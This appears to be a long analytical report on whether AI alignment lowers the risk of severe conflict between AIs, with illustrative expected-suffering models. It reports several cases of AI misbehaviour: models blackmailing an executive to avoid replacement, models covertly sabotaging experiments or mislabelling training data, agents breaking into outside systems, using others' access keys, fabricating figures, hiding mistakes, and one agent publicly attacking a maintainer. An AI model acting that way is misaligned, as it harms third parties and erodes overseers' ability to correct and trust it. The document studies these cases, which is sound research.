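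Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found that the broad pattern held, but every figure they report comes from a single run, and they make no statistical claims about the models. Agents in a town also react to one another, so one fight can set off many. On the first day in the Grok town, one agent punched another, the victim hit back at once, and within 90 minutes a third agent was stealing from the victim. The 183 crimes are therefore closer to one observation than to 183 independent ones. The study used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and a version of Grok that answers without reasoning first.

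The records are also inconsistent. The company's summary gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper's table lists 28 fires for one agent, but its account of events lists 56 for the same agent.

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes the researchers' employer, Emergence AI, as an enterprise AI start-up. The company's summary concludes that training alone can't reliably contain agents and that future systems need formally verified safeguards. That may be right, but the company sells agents to businesses, so it has an interest in persuading customers that choosing a safe model is not enough.

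### Claude agents in the mixed town

Two agents in the mixed town ran on Claude. One never broke the rules, and the other, Kade, broke them three times in 4,122 actions. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora was a Gemini agent that had twice burned Kade's home and the town library.

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct shifts toward that of its neighbours. Retaliation is a simpler description. Nobody burned anything in the all-Claude town, so the study can't show whether Kade changed or had always been ready to retaliate. If Kade had always been ready, a developer that tested Claude agents only among themselves would never find out. The same problem arises with agents that learn in training to punish betrayal but never meet a traitor. Kade's response isn't evidence of spite, though, because it was mild and theft brings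 in credits.

The mixed town seems to have reduced Grok's rule-breaking far more than it increased Claude's. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. But the mixed town's three Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles, so the roles may explain some of the difference. Agents varied a great deal even when they ran on the same model. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's breakdown. The third Gemini agent committed only three, although it was the one instructed to manufacture conflict.

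Crime in the mixed town levelled off partway through the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but the company's summary gives the simpler explanation that seven of the ten had died.

The all-Claude town was peaceful but not especially honest. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits. In the all-Claude town, they found 18 cases in which an agent pleaded for credits while falsely claiming to have none, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The same lie told to five agents counted as five cases, so the number of separate episodes was much smaller. Such lies would still make disputes harder to settle.

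Promises between agents also worked badly. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two bought votes, and one of those recipients gave the money back. Every bribe failed because the money never arrived, the recipient returned it, or the recipient didn't do what was asked. This looks like the commitment problem Fearon described, but the record would look the same if the agents had simply forgotten their promises.

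### Threats to avoid replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would coerce someone. In the main scenario, a model working for a fictional company received information that an executive was about to replace it with another AI, along with a secret that would embarrass him. Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 9 per cent.

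In the most informative version, the model faced no threat of replacement and its goal did not conflict with the company's. None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. A spiteful model might have used the secret anyway, so these models seem to have treated coercion as a means to an end. This gives some support to the comparison in DiGiovanni's claim, because the models became coercive only when they had something at stake that set them against the people in charge.

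That support is limited, however, because the model's instructions had given it the conflicting goal of serving American interests. A model that blackmails someone to carry out its instructions is not unaligned in the usual sense. Blackmail also did not always require a conflict over goals. When the replacement had the same goals as the model, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed someone in 86 per cent of runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped altogether.

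Anthropic also tested a scenario, which it called extremely contrived, in which a model could cause the executive's death. Seven of the ten models tested did so in more than half of their runs. Of these tests, this one comes closest to violence, but it involved one fictional man and no opponent able to fight back.

The blackmail test addresses only one part of the claim about conflict, the readiness to coerce. It measured whether a model would make a threat, not whether it would carry out the threat after a refusal. The test also did not offer a settlement that would have left both sides better off. An AI that resorts to blackmail when it sees no alternative might still prefer a deal when one is available.

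### What newer models do

The blackmail results are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the test without attempting blackmail. Anthropic adds that its methods still can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

A perfect score can mislead if developers train for the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on situations much like the test lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They got better results by training a model to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. They attribute the original blackmail mostly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction in which AIs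 behave badly.

Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to judge whether its situation was real, the model used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the original scenario. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

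Lynch and colleagues then searched for new failures in models from six developers. In simulations, some models secretly changed their overseers' work, helped a user conceal fraud, mislabelled data to influence the training of other models, or coached an employee to leak confidential information. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and the other ten models never did. Many of those ten did interfere openly, however, and told their overseers about it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs.

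Twenty runs can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but they can't show that it is safe. By the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use, a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 16 per cent. They also developed the scenarios by repeatedly testing particular models, so the rates are not a good way to compare different developers' models.

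The motives in these simulations fit poorly with the idea that indifference is the main danger. Gemini interfered because it believed the experiment would take away another model's ability to withdraw its consent. Claude models mislabelled data mostly when accurate labels would have trained other models to stop refusing to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs. These models acted against their overseers out of apparent concern for others. Kokotajlo's worry that an AI with good values could still get into fights describes them better than Bostrom's example of an AI that only wants to calculate pi.

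An obedient AI can be coercive too. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member. The threat served the user's goal, so intent alignment would not have prevented it.

### Incidents involving real people and systems

When Anthropic published its blackmail tests in 2025, it knew of no comparable behaviour outside them. Lynch and colleagues describe a later case in which an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, then published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer who rejected the code. They think the agent was trying to coerce him into reversing his decision. It could also have been retaliating, and the attack alone is not enough to tell which.

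Less dramatic misbehaviour is much more common. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a report for the British research organisation Centre for Long-Term Resilience, identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems. Users had posted the transcripts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals that the developer or user did not intend, but behaviour that was only secretive or only unintended could also count. Some coding agents, for example, bypassed safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. The report found no catastrophic cases.

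The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of 1.7, so greater public interest doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. The comparison does not correct for growth in the number of people using agents, which might explain it.

OpenAI has published several cases from its own development and testing. In the best known, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says such incidents happened largely because mistakes gave agents internet access and because tasks were so hard that the agents resorted to cheating. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning"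 AI behavior*.

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists six more cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. In one, a model looking for a county's earnings figures used somebody else's access key without permission, then made up the figures when it still couldn't find them. In another, a model uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source.

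Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical. The best-known breach of medical data took place in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

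### Harm sought, harm accepted and blunders

These incidents bear differently on the claim about conflict depending on whether the agent set out to harm someone, accepted harm in order to finish a task, or made a mistake. The table sorts some of them by the agent's apparent aim.

| What the agent did | Apparent purpose | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Published an attack on a maintainer | To get its code accepted | Sought |
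| Broke into Hugging Face | To solve a task | Accepted |
| Evaded safeguards and deleted files | To finish its work | Accepted |
| Used somebody else's access key | To answer a question | Accepted |
| Exposed a user's access key in a public log | To look up crime statistics | Blunder |

Only the attack on the maintainer was clearly an attempt to hurt a person, and that harm probably served another goal. In the cases of accepted harm, the agents took what was useful for a task without regard for whose it was, much as Bostrom's theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Scientific American similarly notes that agents can cause damage without an agenda of their own. Fortune (2026) reported the last incident in the table, in which OpenAI's agents also requested one page of a university's website tens of thousands of times.

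Whether an agent accepted harm or blundered into it depends on whether it recognised the harm, and outsiders usually can't tell. This makes the Medicare breach hard to classify. Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor. That fits an agent looking for information better than one that wanted to hurt patients, but it doesn't prove what the agent was trying to do.

Some of OpenAI's cases involve concealment rather than harm to an outsider. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, the company found the model leaving itself notes to hide its mistakes from users. An unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its usual constraints, describing itself as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". Despite its rebellious tone, the same note predicted that dealings with the user would probably benefit both sides, according to Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six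 new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*. The note resembles the personas that emergent misalignment brings out more than it resembles a plan to fight anyone.

Concealment would still matter in a conflict, because an AI that hides its actions is harder to stop. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in the catalogue managed to disable its monitoring systems or erase the evidence from its logs.

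### What incident reports miss

None of these sources can show how often agents misbehave. The 698 incidents amount to about 0.4 per cent of the transcripts, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts that used words associated with scheming, and people rarely post conversations where nothing went wrong. OpenAI similarly describes its own cases as a first set of individual examples, not a full account of what it knows, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

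Companies also miss incidents or keep quiet about them. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, weeks after it happened. OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, which the company chose not to disclose because the behaviour resembled cases it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events.

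Successful coercion is especially likely to stay hidden. The maintainer's case became public because the agent carried out its attack in the open. A person who gives in to a private threat has good reason to keep quiet, so known cases will underrepresent threats that worked. They will also leave out every agent that could have coerced someone but didn't. We can't estimate how willing agents are to make threats without knowing how many threats succeeded and how many agents held back.

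No incident in these records shows an AI starting a violent conflict. Current agents control email accounts, code and computer systems, not armies, so they have had almost no opportunity to start one. The lack of such incidents is therefore only weak evidence that a much more powerful AI would not start a violent conflict.

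## What the evidence implies for the priority of alignment

An unaligned AI's willingness to start terrible wars would be a reason to work on alignment only if an aligned AI in the same position would cause less suffering. The models and experiments so far mostly cover one kind of AI or vary a single trait, such as indifference, so they don't establish whether it would.

The simplest reason to expect an aligned AI to do better is that it should ask its overseers before acting. It tries to do what they want, so it has good reason to check that it has understood them, especially when asking takes little effort and the destruction from a mistaken war can't be undone. An AI with a goal of its own doesn't need anyone's approval, and might hide its plans from people who could stop it.

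An aligned AI would consider losses that its overseers care about and an indifferent AI would ignore, so it would probably make more cautious demands. People who could verify that an AI was aligned would also have no reason to attack it before it grew stronger.

### Aligned AIs in wars that their overseers would reject

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni end their 2022 series on conflict between AGIs by asking whether intent alignment is enough. They call a conflict unendorsed if the AI's human overseer would not have approved of it, on reflection, when the AI was deployed. The timing matters because a crisis can distort people's judgement. An overseer might follow bad advice and order a war, but the war would still be unendorsed if they would have rejected it at deployment.

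The argument uses alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's distinction between intent alignment and capability robustness, which means performing well by one's own standards once in use. An AI can have the first without the second, like a loyal negotiator who is bad at negotiating. For two intent-aligned AIs to fight a war their overseers don't endorse, at least one of them must bargain badly or misunderstand what its overseer wants from the bargaining, and consulting the overseer must also fail to prevent the war.

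An agent with good intentions can still bargain badly. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands an equal share no matter what. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. A humane overseer might well have approved the first agent's policy in advance because an equal share sounds fair, but against this opponent the policy ends in catastrophe.

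An AI can misjudge how bad its overseers would consider a particular war, or how they would want it to approach a hard bargaining problem, including how long to think before committing itself. As an example of the first mistake, suppose an AI in a game of Chicken thinks its overseers value war at 20, when they actually value it at 0, and it sees a one-in-four chance that its rival will commit to demanding 60. The AI calculates that committing is worth 50 and staying flexible 47.5, so it commits. Under the overseers' actual preferences, committing is worth only 45, so they would have refused the one-in-four chance of war that the AI accepted.

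Consultation should catch such mistakes, but the overseers may be dead or out of reach. A signal to the nearest star takes more than four years, so an AI in charge of a distant settlement could not wait for instructions during a crisis. Even on Earth, an attack might leave too little time to consult them.

The overseers may also rely on the AI to understand the situation. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, found that models' values influence the information they give, and that the models mostly don't tell the user. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of an AI bubble bursting when the user was considering investing in its developer, Anthropic, than when the user was considering OpenAI. A similar bias in estimates of a rival's strength could lead an overseer to approve a war on false grounds.

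Early commitments are the most serious of these problems. An AI might bind itself before it realises that its overseers would object, and by the time it asks them, it would be too late to undo the commitment. It might even give up the ability to ask, since a negotiator who can't take new instructions is harder to pressure. Developers could require an AI to get approval before making binding commitments, but a rival that knew about this rule would have more reason to commit first.

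One objection to working on these problems now is that aligned AIs might be able to solve them much faster than people can. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni take this objection seriously and conclude that researchers should leave aside questions that later AI assistants could answer. They consider it more urgent to work out what those assistants must avoid before they have answered anything. They suggest a manual for overseers, which might include instructions for an AI to avoid some kinds of reasoning entirely, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

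DiGiovanni notes that people may not know which research tasks they can trust an AI to do, because it is often hard to check quickly whether conceptual work is correct. Sabotage is less of a worry here than in most safety research, because safe Pareto improvements are supposed to leave every party better off, so a misaligned AI has no clear motive to spoil research on them.

### Reducing conflict when alignment fails

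Preventing the worst conflicts may not require alignment. It would be hard to control in detail how an unaligned AI bargains, but influencing its preferences in cruder ways might still prevent these conflicts.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni illustrate this with two AI systems that answer questions about the vaults they guard. The trainers want truthful answers but can't always check them, so each system may learn to pursue something else, such as answers that people like. If the trainers also select the systems by ranking them against each other, each may come to want the other to fail, whatever it has learned to count as failure. The trainers can remove this pressure by ending the competition, even if they never find out whether the answers are truthful.

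Human evolution supports the same point. An outside observer could hardly have predicted what people would come to value instead of having as many descendants as possible. But an observer who knew that people depended on one another to survive might have predicted that they would sometimes want to help others and sometimes want to hurt them.

This approach has to work early in training, because once an AI behaves well only to satisfy its trainers, changing what they reward may change its behaviour but not its goals. Ending competition also achieves little if there was hardly any, as seems true of today's language models.

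DiGiovanni gives a more general reason for hope, which is that preventing the worst suffering may require solving only parts of the alignment problem, whereas bringing the chance of misalignment close to zero may require a new way of building AI. These parts deserve extra effort only if developers would otherwise neglect them. Developers already have a commercial reason to avoid openly spiteful assistants, but they have much less reason to examine how an assistant would behave in a war between AIs.

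### Wars that the overseers want

An aligned AI does not protect against a war that its overseers have considered and chosen. The nearest historical equivalent is an army that obeys its government, and governments with obedient armies have fought many wars. An aligned AI could be worse than such an army, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire, desert or turn against a war that is going badly, but it could be better if it gave leaders a more accurate idea of their chances of winning.

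80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, argues that we should expect future atrocities by default. It thinks it would be suspicious if atrocities had occurred throughout history and then stopped thirty years ago, especially since past societies did not recognise their own. Greater power makes such moral errors more harmful, and extreme suffering already exists alongside great wealth. This is a good argument against assuming that human control is safe, but it isn't evidence of how often humans with advanced AI would fight, or whether an unaligned AI would fight more often.

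Any comparison with human wars also has to specify a period. If the chance of a major war were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 40 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a hundred. Most such wars would still fall far short of an s-risk.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that intent alignment could make human conflicts harder to contain. People want different things, so AIs that faithfully serve them will also have conflicting aims, and will act on them faster than any human process can settle the disputes. The post adds that AIs can't settle these disputes themselves, because the people affected must endorse the process and respect its outcome.

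The point about speed is persuasive, but the second claim is too strong. Governments let diplomats negotiate for them and then approve the result, and they could use AIs in the same way. The post also shows that the distinction between endorsed and unendorsed conflict is unclear. A leader may approve every hostile step an AI takes without ever wanting the war those steps lead to.

Some overseers may want suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur with the "dark triad" traits, so people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually good at manipulating others and keen to gain power. An aligned AI would make them more capable. According to *What is malevolence?*, such people can be hard to recognise, partly because malevolence comes in degrees and malevolent people can have moral convictions.

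Protection against malevolent users depends on who can give an AI orders. DiGiovanni suggests better security against hackers and stronger checks and balances inside AI companies, and thinks such risks may be easier to reduce than risks from AIs themselves, whose behaviour is harder to predict than people's. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* treats reducing the relative power of sadism as a possible priority in its own right and examines how robust that strategy would be.

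### The effect of one more percentage point

A simple model brings these considerations together. Let a be the probability that alignment succeeds. Let h be the chance of a severe conflict if AI is aligned with humans, and m the chance if it is misaligned. H and M measure how much suffering such a conflict would cause in each case. Expected suffering from conflict is then

a·h·H + (1 − a)·m·M,

and one more percentage point of alignment success changes it by

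0.01 × (h·H − m·M).

The chances h and m resemble A and U in the five-step version of the claim, except that they also include wars the AI doesn't start. Who starts a war matters for judging the AI, but these wars are included because they also cause suffering.

All the numbers in the next table are illustrative. A negative change means that alignment reduces suffering.

| Assumptions | h·H | m·M | Change |
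|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1%, m = 2%, H = M = 100 | 1 | 2 | −0.01 |
| The same, but H = 300 because threats target what a humane AI values | 3 | 2 | +0.01 |
| H = M = 100 again, but h = 3% because overseers use their AIs against each other | 3 | 2 | +0.01 |
| h = 1%, H = 300, but M = 400 because the unaligned AI is spiteful | 3 | 8 | −0.05 |

In the second row, alignment halves the chance of a severe conflict but still increases expected suffering. In general, alignment reduces suffering from conflict only if H/M is smaller than m/h.

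The demand example gives an idea of how large m/h might be. In that example, the indifferent AI was three times as likely to go to war, so wars involving an aligned AI could be almost three times as severe before the benefit disappeared. If the highest possible cost to the rival is 1 instead of 0.4, the limit falls to about 1.3. But these figures compare an AI that minds suffering with one that doesn't, and some aligned AIs would serve people who don't mind it.

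Different kinds of evidence bear on each term.

| Term | Reasons to think it is high | Reasons to think it is low |
|---|---|---|
| m | Indifference leads to larger demands; narrow training can bring out malice | The AI may have no rival able to resist; no model has shown a stable wish for conflict |
| h | Overseers may want war; commercial assistants used nuclear weapons in games they were told to win | The AI can consult its overseers and may share their fear of war |
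| M | An AI without civilians or cities has little reason to limit a war | Two indifferent AIs gain nothing by threatening each other with suffering |
| H | Threats of suffering work against those who care about it | Both sides have people to protect; surrogate goals might deflect threats |

The evidence on m and h mostly concerns the direction of individual effects. The evidence on H and M is weaker still, because it consists of arguments about what each side would want to threaten or spare. H also depends on which other agents exist, because a humane AI faces threats of suffering only if another agent is prepared to make them. That agent might be an unaligned AI that better alignment would have prevented.

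### What marginal alignment work replaces

The model has only two outcomes, so it leaves out near misses. Suppose that a near miss would cause 10 units of suffering on average, compared with 2 for an indifferent AI and 1 for an aligned one. Suppose also that a research project makes alignment one percentage point likelier and a near miss a tenth of a point likelier, both at the expense of indifference. Expected suffering then changes by

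0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 − 0.011 × 2 = −0.002.

Most of the benefit is gone. If the project made a near miss 0.2 points more likely, the change would be +0.006 and the project would do harm.

Some people reply that an AI with a random, indifferent goal was never the likely alternative. Every developer wants its AI to do roughly what it is told and will try the obvious methods, so near misses may happen even without extra alignment research. Better research would then turn near misses into successes, and each percentage point of probability shifted this way would change expected suffering by 0.01 × (1 − 10) = −0.09, nine times the benefit in the original example. Today's language models fit this reply fairly well because they already represent human concerns in detail, but nobody knows whether their successors would fail by mishandling those concerns or by disregarding them.

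### The case for alignment first

People who put alignment first don't need the claim about conflict. An unaligned AI might kill everyone, and preventing that is reason enough for many of them. Alignment also gives us more time to think, as DiGiovanni accepts, whereas people may be unable to correct an unaligned AI that has taken control.

*A case for model persona research* argues that preventing malicious personas from emerging probably reduces both s-risks and existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Research on spite or sadism in language models is a form of alignment research, so people can prioritize it without leaving the field.

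DiGiovanni nevertheless thinks marginal alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. Such work could be good on balance and still do harm under some plausible assumptions. Besides near misses and malevolent users, DiGiovanni worries that an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life widely without preventing serious suffering in it. The conflict model does not include this risk because such suffering can occur without war.

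This is a reasonable judgement about one goal, but it doesn't imply that people should stop working on alignment. Conflict is only one of several considerations, and some of the others support the opposite conclusion.

### Cooperation research

Research on cooperation between AIs aims to make conflict less likely or less severe, whether or not alignment succeeds. DiGiovanni considers it more robust than alignment work for reducing s-risks, and says it receives less attention. Good opportunities are more likely to remain in a neglected field.

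The Center on Long-Term Risk spends much of its effort on this problem. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sets out plans to turn its research on safe Pareto improvements into concrete requests to AI companies. One fairly small request could be to let an AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when no human can be reached. DiGiovanni also plans to test whether current models endorse hasty commitments that would rule out such improvements, and to prepare parts of the research for AI assistants.

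The Center on Long-Term Risk's other main programme studies the personas of language models. The Center used to concentrate on measuring traits that could lead to suffering through conflict. It now tries to understand and steer how such traits emerge, and also considers AIs that would create suffering outside conflict, out of spite, sadism or a wish to punish. The Center, which published the claim about conflict, therefore no longer treats conflict as the only important route to deliberate suffering.

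The Center on Long-Term Risk is small, with a fundraising target of $400,000 for 2026, and it worries about doing harm. Part of its research examines when its own proposals would be safe to carry out, including when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. The Center has also studied whether training models on zero-sum games makes them more spiteful in general, but it had not published that work by the time of the review. The results would bear directly on m and M.

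A larger effort began in 2026. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* announces grants of up to $1 million for research on large numbers of AI agents deployed by different people and companies. The foundation's partners include Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. The foundation argues that making each model safe and aligned is not enough, because interacting agents can fail in new ways, including collusion and conflict. This supports the view that alignment alone is insufficient, although most of the problems the fund covers are much less extreme than war.

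The foundation also supports work on conflicts between people, which alignment does not address. Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites proposals for AI tools that would improve negotiation and conflict resolution. Tilli and Eddington (2025), in *Recent Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation*, list a project that will test an AI-assisted method with professional frontline negotiators. They also list a grant of 373,000 Swedish kronor to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how interactions between AI agents could endanger international peace. In the model, such work would mainly lower h.

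Cooperation research can backfire too, for instance by encouraging agents to make higher demands. And it helps only if powerful AIs or their developers adopt its results.

### Changing what people value

A third group thinks the main problem is human values. In July 2026, jonleighton and david-veldran argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that policymakers have largely overlooked the intense suffering AI could cause. They divide the danger into human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. They consider the last especially neglected. An AI that faithfully adopted present values might lock them in, along with factory farming and a lack of concern for digital minds.

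Conflict appears in more than one of these categories. Under misaligned AI, *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists retaliation and the infliction of suffering to make others comply. Under AI aligned with flawed values, it lists the creation of digital suffering as a conflict strategy. In the model, this suggests that h·H may not be small. But the table of scenarios gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether h·H is larger or smaller than m·M.

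The paper recommends that governments and developers prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally on the basis of compassionate values. Two of these recommendations suit alignment work, since people who can't control an AI can't make it act on better values. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* similarly examines how institutions, policies and norms could reduce suffering, and presents this as an addition to existing concerns such as safety and international competition.

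According to DiGiovanni, every s-risk involves those with most of the power not being sufficiently motivated to prevent it, and better values would address this. Campaigning for such values has risks. People with other values may campaign against them, and the two efforts may cancel out. Wider concern for digital minds could lead future societies to create more of them, some with miserable lives. Wider concern could also make a near miss in alignment worse, because an AI that had learned to care about more beings but mishandled their welfare would harm more of them.

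### How the weight of suffering changes the ranking

People who agree on every probability may still rank alignment and cooperation projects differently, depending on how much weight they give to suffering. Consider an alignment project that raises the chance of success by one percentage point and a cooperation project that makes every severe conflict 1 per cent less bad. We assume that alignment has an even chance of succeeding, that an unaligned AI would cause human extinction in 25 per cent of cases (Redwood Research's rough guess for a takeover), and that an aligned AI never would. We count extinction as a loss of 10 units and multiply all suffering by a weight w.

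The alignment project gains 0.01 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.025 by preventing extinction. It also gains 0.01w by reducing suffering if H = 100, but loses 0.01w by increasing it if H = 300. The cooperation project gains 0.015w if H = 100 and 0.025w if H = 300.

| Weight on suffering (w) | Alignment, H = 100 | Cooperation, H = 100 | Alignment, H = 300 | Cooperation, H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
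| 2 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.150 | −0.075 | 0.250 |

With H = 100, cooperation is the top priority when w is above 5. With H = 300, it is the top priority when w is above about 0.7, and the alignment project does more harm than good when w is above 2.5.

The ranking depends just as much on how effective each project is. If the cooperation project achieved a tenth as much, alignment would come first at every weight when H = 100, and up to a weight of 2 when H = 300. There is no good evidence on how much either kind of work achieves per dollar.

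Moral views differ in both w and the value they place on survival. A classical utilitarian gives suffering no extra weight and counts all the happy lives that extinction would prevent, so extinction might be a loss of far more than 10 units. If it were 100, cooperation would come first only if w were above 50 in the first case and about 7 in the second. DiGiovanni describes several views on which extinction matters less relative to suffering. On some, reducing suffering matters much more than creating good things. Others hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral, which makes extinction a smaller loss without changing w. On the most extreme views, no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. The extinction term then hardly matters, and the priority of alignment depends on whether it raises or lowers the chance of such suffering.

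Someone unsure which moral view is right might favour reducing s-risks because nearly all such views count severe suffering as bad, while they differ on what makes a future good. The opposing argument is that humanity should first survive, so that it has a chance to work out what matters. DiGiovanni answers that futures with vast suffering tend to be ones in which human values no longer shape what happens, so preventing them also preserves that chance. This reply is fair when the danger comes from an unaligned AI, but less convincing when it comes from humans who keep control and use it badly.

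In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that work to avoid catastrophes such as extinction should be complemented by work to make the future flourish. The essays discuss AI rights, the governance of space and better collective decision-making, some of which could also make conflict less likely.

### Whether s-risks are too unlikely to guide priorities

Many people would reject the comparison because they think the probability of such severe conflicts is far below 1 or 2 per cent. If h and m were a thousand times lower, the weights at which cooperation overtakes alignment would be a thousand times higher, about 5,000 in the first case and 700 in the second. Few moral views except the most extreme weigh suffering that heavily. For nearly everyone else, preventing extinction would then decide the comparison, and the claim about conflict would add almost nothing to the case for alignment.

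Others object to letting such speculation guide policy at all. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises accounts in which the arrival of AGI transforms every question of political governance. Assigning numbers to the terms doesn't answer this objection, since the numbers are guesses.

A related worry is that nobody can predict how present actions will affect the distant future, which philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that some events, such as an AI seizing power and protecting its goals, might lock the world into a lasting state. We would then only need to predict which lasting state an action makes more likely, without tracing its effects over thousands of years. But we would still need to know which states are more prone to suffering, and the changing sign of h·H − m·M shows how hard that is.

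Some researchers concerned with s-risks have developed this worry further. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, 2025), listed among the Center on Long-Term Risk's publications, explores the idea that people should set aside consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. It concludes that this favours helping those alive now or soon over trying to shape the far future. Anyone who accepted that approach and was clueless about the sign of h·H − m·M would leave wars between future AIs out of the decision and judge alignment work by its nearer effects, such as preventing the harm that misaligned agents already do.
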